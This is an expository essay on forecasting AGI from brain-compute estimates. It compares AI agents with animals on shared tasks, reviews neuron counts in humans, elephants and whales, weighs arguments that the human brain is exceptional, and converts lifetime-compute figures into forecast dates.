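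The AI playing this game wouldn't have to control every muscle. According to Cannell, a cat's cortex doesn't either, because brainstem circuits produce movements such as walking and jumping, and the cortex only directs them. He would give the AI ready-made animations in place of those circuits. Shah had been judging the whole cat, including its innate abilities, and he accepted that Cannell's ranking made more sense if those didn't count.

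Whether innate abilities should count depends on the purpose of the comparison. P leaves out evolution, so someone testing whether ability follows P should compare only what the cat and the network learned. But someone who wants to know when AI could do everything a cat does has to include innate abilities, because engineers must supply whatever evolution gave the cat.

Another reader objected that cats seem to have the same sort of general intelligence as people, but much less of it. With a patient trainer, a cat can learn to obey commands and perform tricks, but VPT cannot. Cannell replied that OpenAI had also trained VPT with rewards, much as people train cats. He accepted that a cat's brain is more general and uses computation more efficiently, but he doubted that the cat was more capable in the ways that matter for AGI.

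The same question lay behind the dispute over DeepMind's Gato, which Cannell had ranked closer to a raven than to a lizard. Gato used a single network to play Atari games, caption pictures, hold simple conversations and stack blocks with a robot arm. Its range of tasks was far wider than any lizard's, but DeepMind had trained it on examples of these tasks, while a lizard has to cope with whatever it encounters. Cannell ranked Gato without looking up its training compute, so at least that number couldn't influence him. He warned that such comparisons are extremely noisy unless the systems learn in similar surroundings with similar goals.

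Even if Cannell was right to place VPT between a cat and a raven, it needed between 2.5 times (if it equalled a raven) and 25 times (if it equalled a cat) as much computation as the animal. Applying the same ratios to people would raise the requirement for AGI from 10^25 operations to between 2.5 × 10^25 and 2.5 × 10^26. At the recent growth rate of training compute, a factor of 25 would delay the forecast by years rather than decades. If Shah was right that VPT was well below a cat, the requirement would be higher still, and Shah's ranking gives no upper limit on it.

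### Giving AI systems the animals' tasks

Arguments like these are hard to settle because VPT, which plays Minecraft, and cats, which hunt mice, have not attempted the same tasks. A fair test needs a task that both the animal and the AI system can attempt, with comparable experience beforehand. It should include situations new to both, since an agent can master a familiar task by memorising it. It also has to cover many kinds of task, because a chess program would count as cleverer than a cat if the test covered only chess.

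*Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems for awareness, recommends adapting each task to the body and senses of whoever takes it, while still testing the same underlying ability. It argues for using many tasks because a narrow trick may be enough to pass a single test, and a badly adapted test can hide a real ability. Even when comparing only animals, researchers disagree about whether adapted tasks measure the same ability in different species.

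The broadest attempt so far to compare AI systems with whole animals is the Animal-AI Environment, a simulated arena in which an agent collects rewards and avoids hazards. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes its main set of 900 tasks, which researchers based on experiments with animals. In the easiest tasks, the agent goes to food. In harder ones, it must remember food that has rolled out of sight, or push a block to reach food without knocking the food into a hazard. More than 60 teams entered a 2019 competition without seeing the tasks in advance.

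No animals took part, so the AI systems have been compared with children instead. Fifty-nine children aged six to ten played a selection of the tasks and did significantly better overall than the best AI systems. The two leading systems beat the children at simply fetching food and roughly equalled them at choosing between rewards. Tasks that involved hidden objects, quantities or cause and effect were hard for both the children and the AI systems.

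Voudouris and colleagues later tested Dreamer-v3, which had set a new standard in Minecraft by learning to obtain diamonds without any human videos. This made it less open to Shah's complaint about memorising people's strategies. The team let it practise on one version of each Animal-AI task, an advantage that the original competitors didn't have. It would still have come only 25th out of 64, and a simple program that followed hand-written rules would have come 27th. Its skill at Minecraft evidently didn't guarantee that it would be good at what animals do, though the team thought that more training or a better sequence of lessons might have helped.

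Language models did poorly too. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 40 of the tasks. The models managed some of the simplest tasks but very few of the others, and the children did better at every level. Showing the models a worked example made no clear difference.

Lack of computation can't explain these results, because even GPT-3 had 150 times a cat's lifetime compute. The controls are part of the explanation. The children could react at every moment, but a model had to write a short script of moves and saw only a single picture after the script had run. A model that turned all the way round could miss food it had passed halfway through the turn, and models often narrowly missed a target they had nearly lined up with. Mecattaf and colleagues recognised that difficulty steering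 might have hidden some of the models' reasoning ability. The models are also more than two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to what 2026 models could do.

Each task in *CheeseBench* (2026) reproduces a published rodent experiment. The language model gets no task-specific instructions, and its only feedback is a numerical reward. This is closer to the animal's situation, since rodents can't be told the rules.

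### Mice and machines in the same maze

A few research teams have compared AI with animals on the same task. For *Mouse vs. AI*, Schneider, Canzano and colleagues (2025) built a virtual landscape with trees, grass and moving shadows. A mouse ran on a floating ball surrounded by screens and had five seconds to reach an object that blended into the background. AI agents did the same task using only the view ahead. The team then added fog and other visual changes to test whether the mice and agents could still find the object.

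The mice took about 13 sessions to become experts, which meant succeeding in at least 70% of trials. Schneider and colleagues reported that the mice maintained high success rates when the scene changed, while the first AI agents often failed. They then invited others to build better agents. *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (Pham, Dao and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning agent, which succeeded in 96.8% of trials on average and in 94% under the worst conditions.

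That is well above the mice's 70%, but 70% was the score a mouse needed to count as an expert, not its average in the altered scenes. The agent also had some practice in fog, whereas the mice trained only under normal conditions, according to the competition's guide, Mouse vs. AI. And a mouse works for water and loses interest once it has drunk enough, a problem the agent doesn't have. So the result shows that AI can do this task reliably, but not whether it beats a mouse, or by how much.

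The winning agent used a small network, with two main layers for processing images and 1.4 million parameters, and trained for about 1.75 million steps. Based on these figures, its training compute was probably between 10^13 and 10^15 operations, at most a hundredth of Cannell's figure for a honeybee. This doesn't mean that a mouse's intelligence takes less computation than a bee's, because the agent learned only one of the mouse's many skills. For the same reason, a single shared task can't be used to work out how much training compute equals a whole brain.

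Pham and colleagues also trained a bigger, 24-layer network, but that didn't help either. It averaged 81% and fell to 51% in the worst conditions. They blamed overfitting, meaning the network had learned details of the training scenes that were no use elsewhere. We would expect something like this from Cannell's rule that a network's capacity should be roughly proportional to its data.

Similar scores can also come from very different behaviour. In *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025), eight mice had to cross an arena to reach water while a robot chased them and blew puffs of air at them. An AI agent did the same in a simulation. The mice got across without the robot catching them in 86% of runs, and the agent in about 80%.

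The mice explored 77% of the arena, while the agent explored 21%. About 70% of the mice's paths kept close to the walls, and none of the agent's did. Mice waited near the entrance when they couldn't see the robot, while the agent headed straight for the goal. A mouse avoided the robot after one puff of air, but the agent usually needed several. When Han and colleagues had a language model control the simulated mouse, the model took risks much like the agent's.

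Some of this difference came from the scoring. The researchers gave the agent one point for reaching the goal and took one away for each capture, so a risky short cut could be a sensible choice. Mice evolved to be cautious over millions of years in which capture meant death. The mice's ability to learn from one bad experience is a more important difference, because a machine in the real world can't always make the same mistake several times safely. Han and colleagues noted that evolution had prepared the mice for this lesson too.

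AI systems lost most clearly to animals in a maze of identical-looking forks. *Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?* (Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared earlier results from mice in complete darkness with those of people in a virtual copy of the maze, who could see only a step or two ahead. In an hour, the mice collected an average of 18.6 rewards and the people 16.4. Two AI systems, a version of the Atari player DQN and OpenAI's language model o1-mini, collected none when they received information only about the squares next to them.

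Then the researchers gave the AI systems their exact position and direction. DQN learned the best route after 100,000 steps, which took about a minute on one graphics chip. The language model found a few rewards in 600 steps, which took seven hours and cost $15, and it did worse than the average mouse. The basic version of DQN has no memory of earlier steps, so without its position it probably couldn't tell one fork from another. A mouse keeps track of where it is without help. For both mice and people, the first trip home was faster than the trip to the reward.

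People did no better than mice in this maze, although they have far more lifetime compute. Some were slowed down by a rule they already knew, to keep following one wall. If a task can't distinguish people from mice, matching a mouse on it doesn't show that an AI system has mouse-level general intelligence. Guimarães and colleagues also tested only two AI systems, neither among the strongest now available.

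### Missing abilities and the problem of robots

Many neuroscientists and some prominent AI researchers think that AI still lacks something basic that all mammals have. Anthony Zador and colleagues wrote in 2023 that many leading AI researchers believed it would take major breakthroughs to build a system that could do everything a mouse can, let alone a person. They proposed testing whether an artificial animal could deal with the physical world as skilfully as a living one. Their co-author Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has often said that even the best language models understand the physical world less well than a house cat does.

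This claim would be easier to test if it came with a list of the missing abilities. The experiments with mice suggest that two of them are learning a lasting lesson from one bad experience and keeping track of one's position in an unfamiliar place. Neither is obviously beyond deep learning. DQN needed only a way to know where it was, and Han and colleagues made their agent behave much more like a mouse by giving extra weight to its captures and penalising uncertainty. The overlap between the places visited by the agent and the mice rose from 21% to 86%. But the researchers had to work out what was missing and add it by hand, and LeCun and Zador could fairly reply that a mouse already has all of it.

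It is less clear that AGI requires these abilities. Moravec observed in 1988 that it is easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old child. If AGI means the ability to do people's cognitive work, a system could qualify even if it were worse than a cat at climbing a bookcase. LeCun's objection matters more if people's reasoning and planning depend on the same understanding of the physical world that cats have, because a system without it should then also fail at some purely intellectual work.

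Cannell had expected robots to lag behind other AI. One reason was that a robot's power is limited by its battery and the need to stay cool. Another was memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from memory. A network that controls one robot has to fetch its parameters again at every step, while a data centre can fetch them once and use them for many customers at the same time. He estimated that chips small enough for a typical robot can fetch at most a few hundred gigabytes per second, a rate he compared to a honeybee's brain.

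By Cannell's figures, a bee has 10^9 synapses. If each takes about one byte to store and the network runs at 100 steps per second, the chip must fetch 100 gigabytes per second. A cat's 1.2 × 10^12 synapses would need about 120,000 gigabytes per second. A robot could instead get its instructions by radio from a large computer elsewhere, but Cannell thought this would create new problems. His third reason was that capable robot bodies were too expensive.

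These are good reasons not to expect a robot cat soon after a network reaches a cat's training compute. They also weaken the argument that AI is unintelligent because robots are clumsy. But they don't explain poor performance in simulations such as the Animal-AI arena, where an agent needs no battery or body. Those failures must come from the design, the training or the controls.

Progress in robotics is hard to use for comparing AI systems with animals, because engineers build robots for the jobs people want done. The BEHAVIOR challenge at Stanford, for example, tests robot-control programs on household tasks in simulation. BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks the 2025 entries by the share of each task's goals that a program completes, so a program can earn credit without finishing any task. A good score would mean that a program was useful for housework, which cats don't do, so it wouldn't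 show how the program compares with a cat. Cannell guessed in 2022 that driving might require the intelligence of a raven, and said he wouldn't be surprised if AGI arrived before driverless cars became common. By 2026, driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several cities, but driving well doesn't show that a car can do the other things a raven can, such as solve puzzles, hide food and find it again.

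The most direct test would be to train a single network, with a cat's lifetime compute, to live as a cat does in a simulation or a robot. One sceptical reader urged Cannell to try something similar, and was 80% confident that the network would do no better than the animal if the test accounted for an animal's flexibility. Cannell expected nobody would pay for it. He thought even a faithful model of a honeybee might come after AGI, because artificial bees have so little commercial value.

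## Testing whether the human brain is exceptional beyond scale

Even a network that matched a cat in every respect would be weak evidence about AGI if people reason with some mechanism that cats lack. Cannell's main evidence against such a mechanism came from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who helped develop a way to count the cells in a whole brain.

### Counting neurons

Textbooks used to give the human brain 100 billion neurons. When Herculano-Houzel and her colleague Roberto Lent asked senior neuroscientists about the number in 2007, none could name a study that had measured it. Neurons are hard to count because some parts of the brain hold them much more densely than others, so a few small samples can mislead. Herculano-Houzel and Lent got round this by turning the tissue into a uniform liquid first. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition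 of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, describe the steps:

1. Cut the brain into its main parts and grind each one in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei floating free.
2. Add a dye that makes DNA glow, and shake the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread.
3. Count the nuclei in a few tiny samples and scale up to the whole volume. Each cell has one nucleus, so this gives the number of cells.
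4. Add an antibody that sticks to a protein in the nuclei of neurons, and check at least 500 nuclei to see what share of them are neurons.
5. Multiply the number of cells by that share.

In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) used such counts to relate a brain's mass, M, to its number of neurons, N. The relationship is M ∝ N^a, where the exponent a differs between groups of animals. For rodents it is 1.55, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy. For primates it is 1.06, so the same increase in neurons makes the brain only about 11 times as heavy. Larger rodents have larger neurons, while primate neurons stay about the same size. As a result, a capuchin monkey has more than twice as many neurons as a capybara, a rodent whose brain is almost 50% heavier.

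Herculano-Houzel then used the two rules to predict the contents of a brain weighing 1.5 kg, and compared the predictions with counts from human brains:

| Neurons (billions) | Rodent rule | Primate rule | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 12 | 93 | 86 |
| Cerebral cortex | 2 | 25 | 16 |
| Cerebellum | 10 | 61 | 69 |

The primate rule came only from other species, so its estimate for humans was a real prediction, and for the whole brain it was only 8% too high. It was less accurate for the cortex, which has about a third fewer neurons than the rule predicts. This shortfall doesn't support the view that the human cortex is special, since people who hold that view would expect a surplus. Humans also fit other primate patterns. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the ratio of neurons in the human cortex to those in the brainstem and other deep structures is as expected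 for a primate, and is not the highest among primates.

The figure of 86 billion neurons is much less certain than its popularity suggests, because it is the average of only four men's brains. In *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), the mathematician Alain Goriely calculated how far this average could be from the truth. The four counts had a standard deviation of 8.1 billion, which gives a standard error of 8.1 / √4, or about 4 billion. With so few brains, the 95% margin is 3.18 times the standard error, so the average for all men could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. Lent's group later used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with a range of 61 to 73 billion. The women's brains were lighter and older, but Goriely found no convincing explanation for the gap. Among the five, the heavier brains did not have more neurons.

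Estimates for the cortex vary even more. *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and individual counts from about 7 to 32 billion.

An error of this size hardly matters for P, since other parts of the estimate are uncertain by orders of magnitude. It doesn't make people look exceptional either. For a brain of those five women's average weight, the primate rule predicts about 81 billion neurons and the rodent rule about 11 billion, so a count of 67 billion is still much closer to the primate prediction. But Goriely also warned against building scaling laws on such small samples, and many of the animal counts are based on one brain each. The data can show that people are roughly ordinary primates in this respect, but not that they fit the rule to within a few percent.

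### Elephants and whales

Elephants and whales have bigger brains than people, so they are the obvious test of any theory that scale explains human intelligence. In *The human advantage*, Herculano-Houzel (2016) argued that people still have more neurons in the cortex than any other animal, because primates pack them so densely.

Cannell wrote that the elephant brain has 2.6 × 10^9 neurons, "about 3x that of the human brain", but 2.6 billion is about a thirtieth of the human total. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) originally reported 257 billion, or 2.6 × 10^11, so Cannell's exponent was too small by two. The error doesn't affect his conclusion because he based it on the number of neurons in the cortex, which he gave correctly.

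The elephant's cortex weighs more than twice as much as a person's but has only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of the human number. Another 251 billion, 97.5% of the brain's total, are in the cerebellum. Herculano-Houzel and her team suggest that these neurons help control the trunk or process the very low sounds elephants use to communicate. Cannell left them out because most neurons in the cerebellum are tiny cells with only a handful of synapses each, so they add little to P.

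That is a good reason, but Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues did change their theory after counting the elephant's neurons. They had previously proposed that cognitive ability follows the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined, which implies that an elephant should be far more intelligent than a person. After the count, they concluded that the number in the cortex is what matters.

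The numbers for whales depend on who did the counting. The usual alternative to the liquid method is to count neurons in small frames placed at random on thin slices of brain, and then scale up. These are the results for the cortex, in billions of neurons, next to the number that a formula for the animal's own group would predict from the mass of its brain:

| Animal | Brain mass (g) | Predicted | Counted in liquid | Counted in slices |
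|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 | 24.5 | 16.3 | 21–26 |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 8.2 | 6–7 | none |
| African elephant | 4,420 | 5.5 | 5.6 | none |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 12.8 |
| Short-finned pilot whale | 2,818 | 3.0 | 11.8 (doubtful) | none |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3,062–4,618 | 3.1–4.0 | none | 37.2 |
| Killer whale | 6,052 | 4.7 | none | 43.1 |

Cannell used an estimate of 37.2 billion cortical neurons for the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, from *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014). Mortensen and colleagues concluded that the number of cortical neurons cannot explain why people are cleverer than whales. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, who include Herculano-Houzel, think the counts made from brain slices are far too high. Their own count for the minke whale is a quarter of the earlier count for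 that species.

They blame the difference on sampling. The earlier team examined 12 or 13 of the minke whale's 3,000 or so slices and counted no more than 215 neurons per brain. Mortensen and colleagues counted about 200 per brain, so each neuron counted stood for nearly 190 million. But sparse random sampling should produce errors in both directions, and the estimates for all ten pilot whales fell between 29 and 46 billion neurons. If the true number is about 3 billion, something else must have inflated every estimate.

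Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues have a better argument from density. The pilot whale figure would make neurons in its cortex more than ten times as dense as expected from the whale's relatives on land, such as giraffes and pigs. For the minke whale, the two methods give roughly the same number of other brain cells and differ only on neurons. The killer whale figure comes from measurements by Sam Ridgway and colleagues in *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* (2019). Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues object that Ridgway's team averaged the layers of the cortex as if they were equally thick, although the outermost layer is thick and has few neurons.

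The liquid method has also produced one unexpected result. The blog post *Do the Large Cetacean Brains Deny the "Human Advantage"* (2026) describes a count of 11.8 billion neurons for a short-finned pilot whale, from Avelino-de-Souza's doctoral thesis. This is about four times what Herculano-Houzel had predicted. She told the blogger that the brain had been in preservative for so long that the team couldn't be certain which nuclei belonged to neurons. She now has a better-preserved brain from a beluga, another toothed whale, which could help resolve the uncertainty.

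Cannell's formula gives very different results for the pilot whale depending on how neuron numbers are estimated. He said the whale matures about 50% faster than a person, so it has about two-thirds as long to learn. If we use slice counts for both species and assume equal numbers of synapses per neuron, the whale's P is about the same as a person's. If we use the liquid count for people and the predicted number for the whale, the whale's P is about a seventh of a person's. Cannell mixed the two methods, which made the whale look larger than either method alone would.

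He accepted that the pilot whale might have more synapses than a person, but he attributed its lack of technology to other factors. It matures sooner and lives in the open ocean, where it has little to learn from and few chances to use tools. A large brain also uses only a small share of such a heavy animal's energy, so evolution could have enlarged it without much selection pressure.

Another problem is that P depends on the number of synapses, not neurons. Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) reports that the few available measurements suggest brain tissue has about the same density of synapses in every species. If that is right, an elephant's cortex has about twice as many synapses as a person's, because it is about twice as large. Its neurons are 10 to 40 times the size of those in other mammals, so each has room for many more synapses. Cannell assumed 1,000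 synapses per neuron when he estimated P for the cat and the raven, and his argument about elephants depends on a similar assumption.

The minke whale is evidence against whales having a higher P than people. Its cortical neurons have shorter branches and fewer contact points than a giraffe's, although its brain is much larger. People plausibly have the highest P of any animal, but this is not certain because nobody has counted the synapses in a whole elephant or whale brain. If some whale or elephant does have a higher P, something besides P must explain why only people build cities, perhaps hands, culture, or the special mechanism that Cannell rejects.

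### Did evolution add something new?

Cannell gave three arguments against a special human design:

1. Neuroscientists have found hardly any sign of a major new mechanism in the human brain. If there were one, they would probably have found it by 2022.
2. Evolution had too little time. Early humans emerged over roughly a million years, or 100,000 generations. The Cambrian explosion, when most major animal groups appeared, lasted about 20 million years, and its animals lived for less than a year, so it involved at least 100 times as many generations. Cannell thought our ancestors had time to adjust a few settings, such as brain size, but not to develop a new architecture.
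3. The main parts of the human brain, including the cortex, the cerebellum and the deeper structures that relay signals and select actions, exist in other mammals and do similar jobs there.

Biologists broadly agree that mouse and primate brains share most of their parts. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* says that almost all the structures and cell types in a mouse's brain also occur in primates, but stresses that species differ substantially. The idea that the human brain has the same parts with adjusted settings also has support. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor for the evolution* attributes the human brain's size and structure mainly to fast foetal brain growth continuing into infancy, which required changes to only a few regulatory genes.

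These arguments are strong against a new organ or a complicated new circuit, but weaker against a small change in how existing circuits connect or learn. An anatomist can see that people and chimpanzees both have a prefrontal cortex, but not what each computes with it. 100,000 generations may be too few for a complicated structure to evolve, but a simple change with large effects could need only a few mutations. The anthropologist Ralph Holloway argued in *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution* that the brain's reorganisation mattered at least as much as its growth.

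Cannell also argued from the history of AI. People have suggested that the special human ability is first planning, as in chess, then pattern recognition, then language. Each time, computers acquired much of the ability when researchers gave known methods more computation. This is good evidence that those abilities don't need a uniquely human brain, but it can't rule out that some other ability does.

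### A threshold for culture

If the human brain has no special mechanism, Cannell still has to explain why people are so different from chimpanzees. A person has about two and a half times as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee. Even if people also learn for three times as long, the difference in P is less than a factor of ten. By Cannell's figures, a raven's P exceeds a cat's by the same factor, but ravens have not developed anything like human technology.

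Cannell argues that a slightly larger brain and a longer childhood carried our ancestors across a threshold. Animals below it occasionally invent useful tricks, but the tricks die out because too few others learn them. Once a group crosses the threshold, it learns tricks faster than it forgets them, and knowledge accumulates. Cannell compares this to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose that each individual who knows a trick passes it on to 0.9 others, on average. After 20 rounds of teaching, the number who know it falls to 12% of the original. If each passes it on to 1.1 others, the number grows almost sevenfold. A small improvement in the ability to learn and teach could make a very large difference in the long run.

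Once culture began to accumulate, a bigger brain became more valuable because there was more to learn. Cannell thought this increased the evolutionary pressure for large brains, long childhoods and nimble hands. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* also describes human evolution as cycles that reinforce one another, some within a lifetime and some across generations.

Language made the accumulated knowledge easy to share. An animal learns only from its own life. Cannell estimated that a human life provides about 10^16 bits of experience. An educated person also learns from a highly compressed record of everyone else's experience, which he put at 10^27 bits. That is 10^11 times as much, and the multiple is roughly the number of people who have ever lived. He thought a person raised by animals would be just a clever animal.

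The theory fits the timing fairly well. People had brains of modern size for more than 100,000 years before anyone farmed, which would be strange if a better brain led directly to technology. But culture alone is not enough to explain human abilities. Several researchers have raised chimpanzees among people and taught them signs, and none learned language as a child does. So the human brain must also be better at learning from culture, and Cannell has to attribute that to a difference in P of less than ten. Herculano-Houzel thought this was possible, because neurons work in combination. She suggested that abilities might rise exponentially with the number of neurons, and perhaps jump at certain points.

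Only one species has crossed the threshold, so nobody can check whether others cross it at the same brain size. The theory would be easier to test if it predicted how large a brain, or how long a childhood, is enough to cross it.

If Cannell is right, AI has an advantage over early humans, because a model that learns from text starts with the record of human culture and doesn't have to create that culture. By Cannell's count, creating it took about 10^11 lifetimes of 10^25 operations each, or 10^36 operations, though most of those people invented nothing that lasted. His figure of 10^25 operations is the compute one person uses to learn from a culture and perhaps add a little to it.

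### Evidence that people are different

Biologists have found differences between human brains and those of other animals. Such a difference refutes Cannell's premise only if it gives people an ability that greater size and longer learning could not. For it to cast doubt on his forecast too, artificial networks must also lack that ability.

Several known genetic changes seem to have worked by increasing scale. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor* proposes that extra copies of a stretch of DNA called DUF1220 increased the number of neurons in monkeys, apes and especially people. If so, DUF1220 helps explain how the human brain grew, which supports Cannell. Cécile Charrier and colleagues reported in 2012 that SRGAP2C, a gene found only in humans, makes the contact points on neurons in the mouse cortex mature more slowly and become more numerous. These changes also look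 like a longer learning period and greater capacity. Better evidence against Cannell would be a gene that changed the rule by which synapses learn, if an equally large brain without that change could not learn to reason as people do.

One experiment comes closer to this. In 2013 Xiaoning Han and colleagues transplanted into young mice human cells that develop into glia, which support neurons and help regulate their synapses. The mice's synapses strengthened more readily, and the mice did better on several learning tasks. Their brains were no bigger, so scale can't explain the improvement. When a reader told Cannell about this work, he said he would not have predicted it. He suggested that the human cells might raise the learning rate but use more energy, which could make sense in a large brain but not in a small one. The experiment compared human cells only with mouse cells, so it doesn't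 show whether chimpanzee cells would have the same effect.

Human neurons have unusual electrical properties too. In 2021, Lou Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues made electrical recordings from large cortical neurons in ten mammal species, from shrews to humans. Neurons have pores called ion channels, which let electric charge in and out. In nine of the species, the number of channels varied with neuron size so that a given volume of cortex conducted about the same current. Human neurons had far fewer channels than this pattern predicted.

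This is a clear exception to the idea that people are scaled-up primates in every way. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues suggested that having fewer channels saves energy that the brain can use for other things. If that is the only effect, it is another way to meet the energy needs of a larger brain. The finding would matter more if somebody showed that having fewer channels lets a human neuron do much more computation than a monkey's, since estimates of P assume that the two do about the same amount. The ten species included no apes other than humans, so the change may have occurred before the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

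Claims about special human cells have failed this kind of test before. In 2005 John Allman thought von Economo neurons, large spindle-shaped cells in brain areas involved in quick decisions, occurred only in apes and people. Within a few years, other researchers found them in whales, and a team that included Allman found them in elephants.

Scientists have disputed for longer whether the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, is unusually large in people. Many used to think it was. In 2016 Mariana Gabi, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported that people have no greater share of their neurons there than other primates do, as Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) explains. Two years later, Chad Donahue and colleagues measured its volume with brain scans and found that its share of the cortex is about 1.2 times as large in people as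 in chimpanzees, and up to 1.9 times as large as in macaques. The answer depends partly on whether one measures neurons or volume, and on where one draws the region's boundary. Herculano-Houzel also accepts that area 10, a smaller area within the prefrontal cortex, may have relatively more neurons in people.

Even the larger estimates do little to weaken Cannell's premise. If planning needs a larger share of the brain, engineers can devote more of a network to it. Refuting the premise would require showing that the human prefrontal cortex works differently, not just that it is larger.

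Other arguments for a special mechanism start from what people can do. In 2008 the psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that only people can reason about relations between relations. An animal may learn that two objects are the same, or that one is above another. But seeing that a nest is to a bird as a kennel is to a dog requires comparing one relation with another, even though the objects look nothing alike. Penn and his co-authors thought animals' apparent successes at this had simpler explanations, and that this one difference could account for much of what is distinctive about human thought.

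Even if they are right about animals, the ability may not need its own mechanism. It could come from a larger brain that has grown up with language. To challenge Cannell's forecast, they would have to show that a general learning system cannot acquire the ability. That now looks doubtful, since Holyoak himself reported in 2023, with Taylor Webb and Hongjing Lu, that GPT-3 solved many kinds of analogy as well as students did.

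Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky made a similar claim about grammar in their 2016 book *Why Only Us*. They argued that human language depends on a single operation, Merge, which joins two items into a new unit. Merge can then join that unit to something else, so "apples" becomes "ate apples" and then "she ate apples", without limit. They thought Merge arose once, quite recently, from a small change in the brain's wiring. Cannell's argument about evolutionary time doesn't apply to their theory, which requires only that one small change.

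To refute the premise, Berwick and Chomsky would need to show that a larger primate brain without this change could not learn grammar, however much language it heard, and nobody can run that experiment. Networks with no built-in Merge learn to write grammatically, some from about as many words as a child hears. That doesn't prove that children learn grammar in the same way. But even if Merge is unique to people, AI systems have learned to produce grammatical language another way, so the lack of Merge is very unlikely to be what keeps them from AGI.

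### What if networks lack something that all brains share?

Even if Cannell is completely right that a human brain is just a chimpanzee brain with more neurons and a longer childhood, it doesn't follow that deep learning has what the two brains share. Evolution may have produced an excellent learning algorithm long before the first ape, and networks trained with 10^25 operations may still lack it.

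Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies how brain-like AI might work, thinks that the cortex runs a fairly simple and general learning algorithm, that nobody has yet discovered it, and that language models do not use it. If he is right, the main obstacle to AGI is finding that algorithm, not a shortage of chips. *Foom & Doom 1* revisits an old scenario called "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computation. Most researchers have lost interest in this scenario as large language models have improved, but Byrnes still takes it seriously because he expects a different kind of AI to replace those models.

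Byrnes had considered what would follow such a discovery in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*. The lifetime anchor is the estimate in Bio Anchors that a human brain's development takes 10^24 FLOP. Cotra gave it a weight of only 5%. Byrnes thinks it is roughly the compute a brain-like algorithm would need once somebody had found it. Engineers would still have to rewrite the algorithm to run efficiently on many chips, and then pay for the training runs.

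Cannell replies to this kind of objection that the software gap is between AI and brains in general, and that it is closing. He agreed that the brain learns more efficiently than today's networks, but he thought its method resembled backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how to adjust a network's parameters. He also thought the main principles of the brain's design were increasingly public knowledge. In 2023 he listed features that language models such as GPT-4 still lacked, including the ability to feed their internal activity back into themselves and the components that brains use for planning. He expected researchers to add these soon, and thought most would make AI more efficient without causing a sudden leap.

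Networks acquired vision and language skills without anyone first discovering how the cortex learns, which favours Cannell's view. Byrnes's view is supported by how little data brains need to learn. Mice can learn a lasting lesson from a single puff of air, and children become fluent from a tiny fraction of the words that large models train on. Mice have far smaller brains than people and almost no culture, so neither scale nor anything uniquely human can explain how they learn from so little experience.

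Even so, the missing piece may be something other than a new algorithm for the cortex. One of Byrnes's readers had built computer models of the basal ganglia, a group of deeper brain structures that help select actions, and suspected that language models mainly lack an equivalent of these. If so, AGI might be a language model with some additions, which is close to Cannell's view. Another reader pointed out that neuroscientists have long looked for the brain's main learning algorithm without finding it, and saw no compelling reason to expect success within five or ten years.

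A forecaster who agrees with Byrnes can still use the brain's lifetime compute to estimate how much compute AGI will need after the discovery. But companies could pass that amount of training compute many years before the discovery or soon after it, and growth in their chip spending is a poor guide to which will happen.

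## Turning brain equivalence into a date

If learning on a human scale takes 10^25 operations, a forecaster next has to work out when companies will train AI systems with that much. Cannell started from a survey of past training runs, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, and extended its two main trends. One covered ordinary projects, and the other covered the much larger ones that big technology companies had begun to pay for. He adjusted both for the approaching end of some improvements in chips. Then he marked the lifetime compute of four brains on the same graph and read off when AI should be about as capable as each:

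- **Roundworm:** the mid-1990s
- **Honeybee:** 2012 to 2016
- **Raven:** 2016 to 2024
- **Human:** 2026 to 2032

Cannell's estimate of the human figure was uncertain by about an order of magnitude, so he drew it as a band. The dates run roughly from when the first large projects enter the band to when most are above it.

The earlier dates agree with his table. AlexNet passed the honeybee's figure in 2012, and GPT-3 had passed the raven's by 2020. But this agreement checks only the arithmetic, because AlexNet could use more computation than a bee without being as capable as one.

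The dates for human brain equivalence look conservative. Between AlexNet in 2012 and Chinchilla in 2022, training compute rose by a factor of 1.2 million, or about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest projects would have reached 10^25 in about 2024, and they reached it in 2023. Cannell's dates are later partly because he expected growth to slow and partly because they mark when most large projects, not just the leaders, would reach that level.

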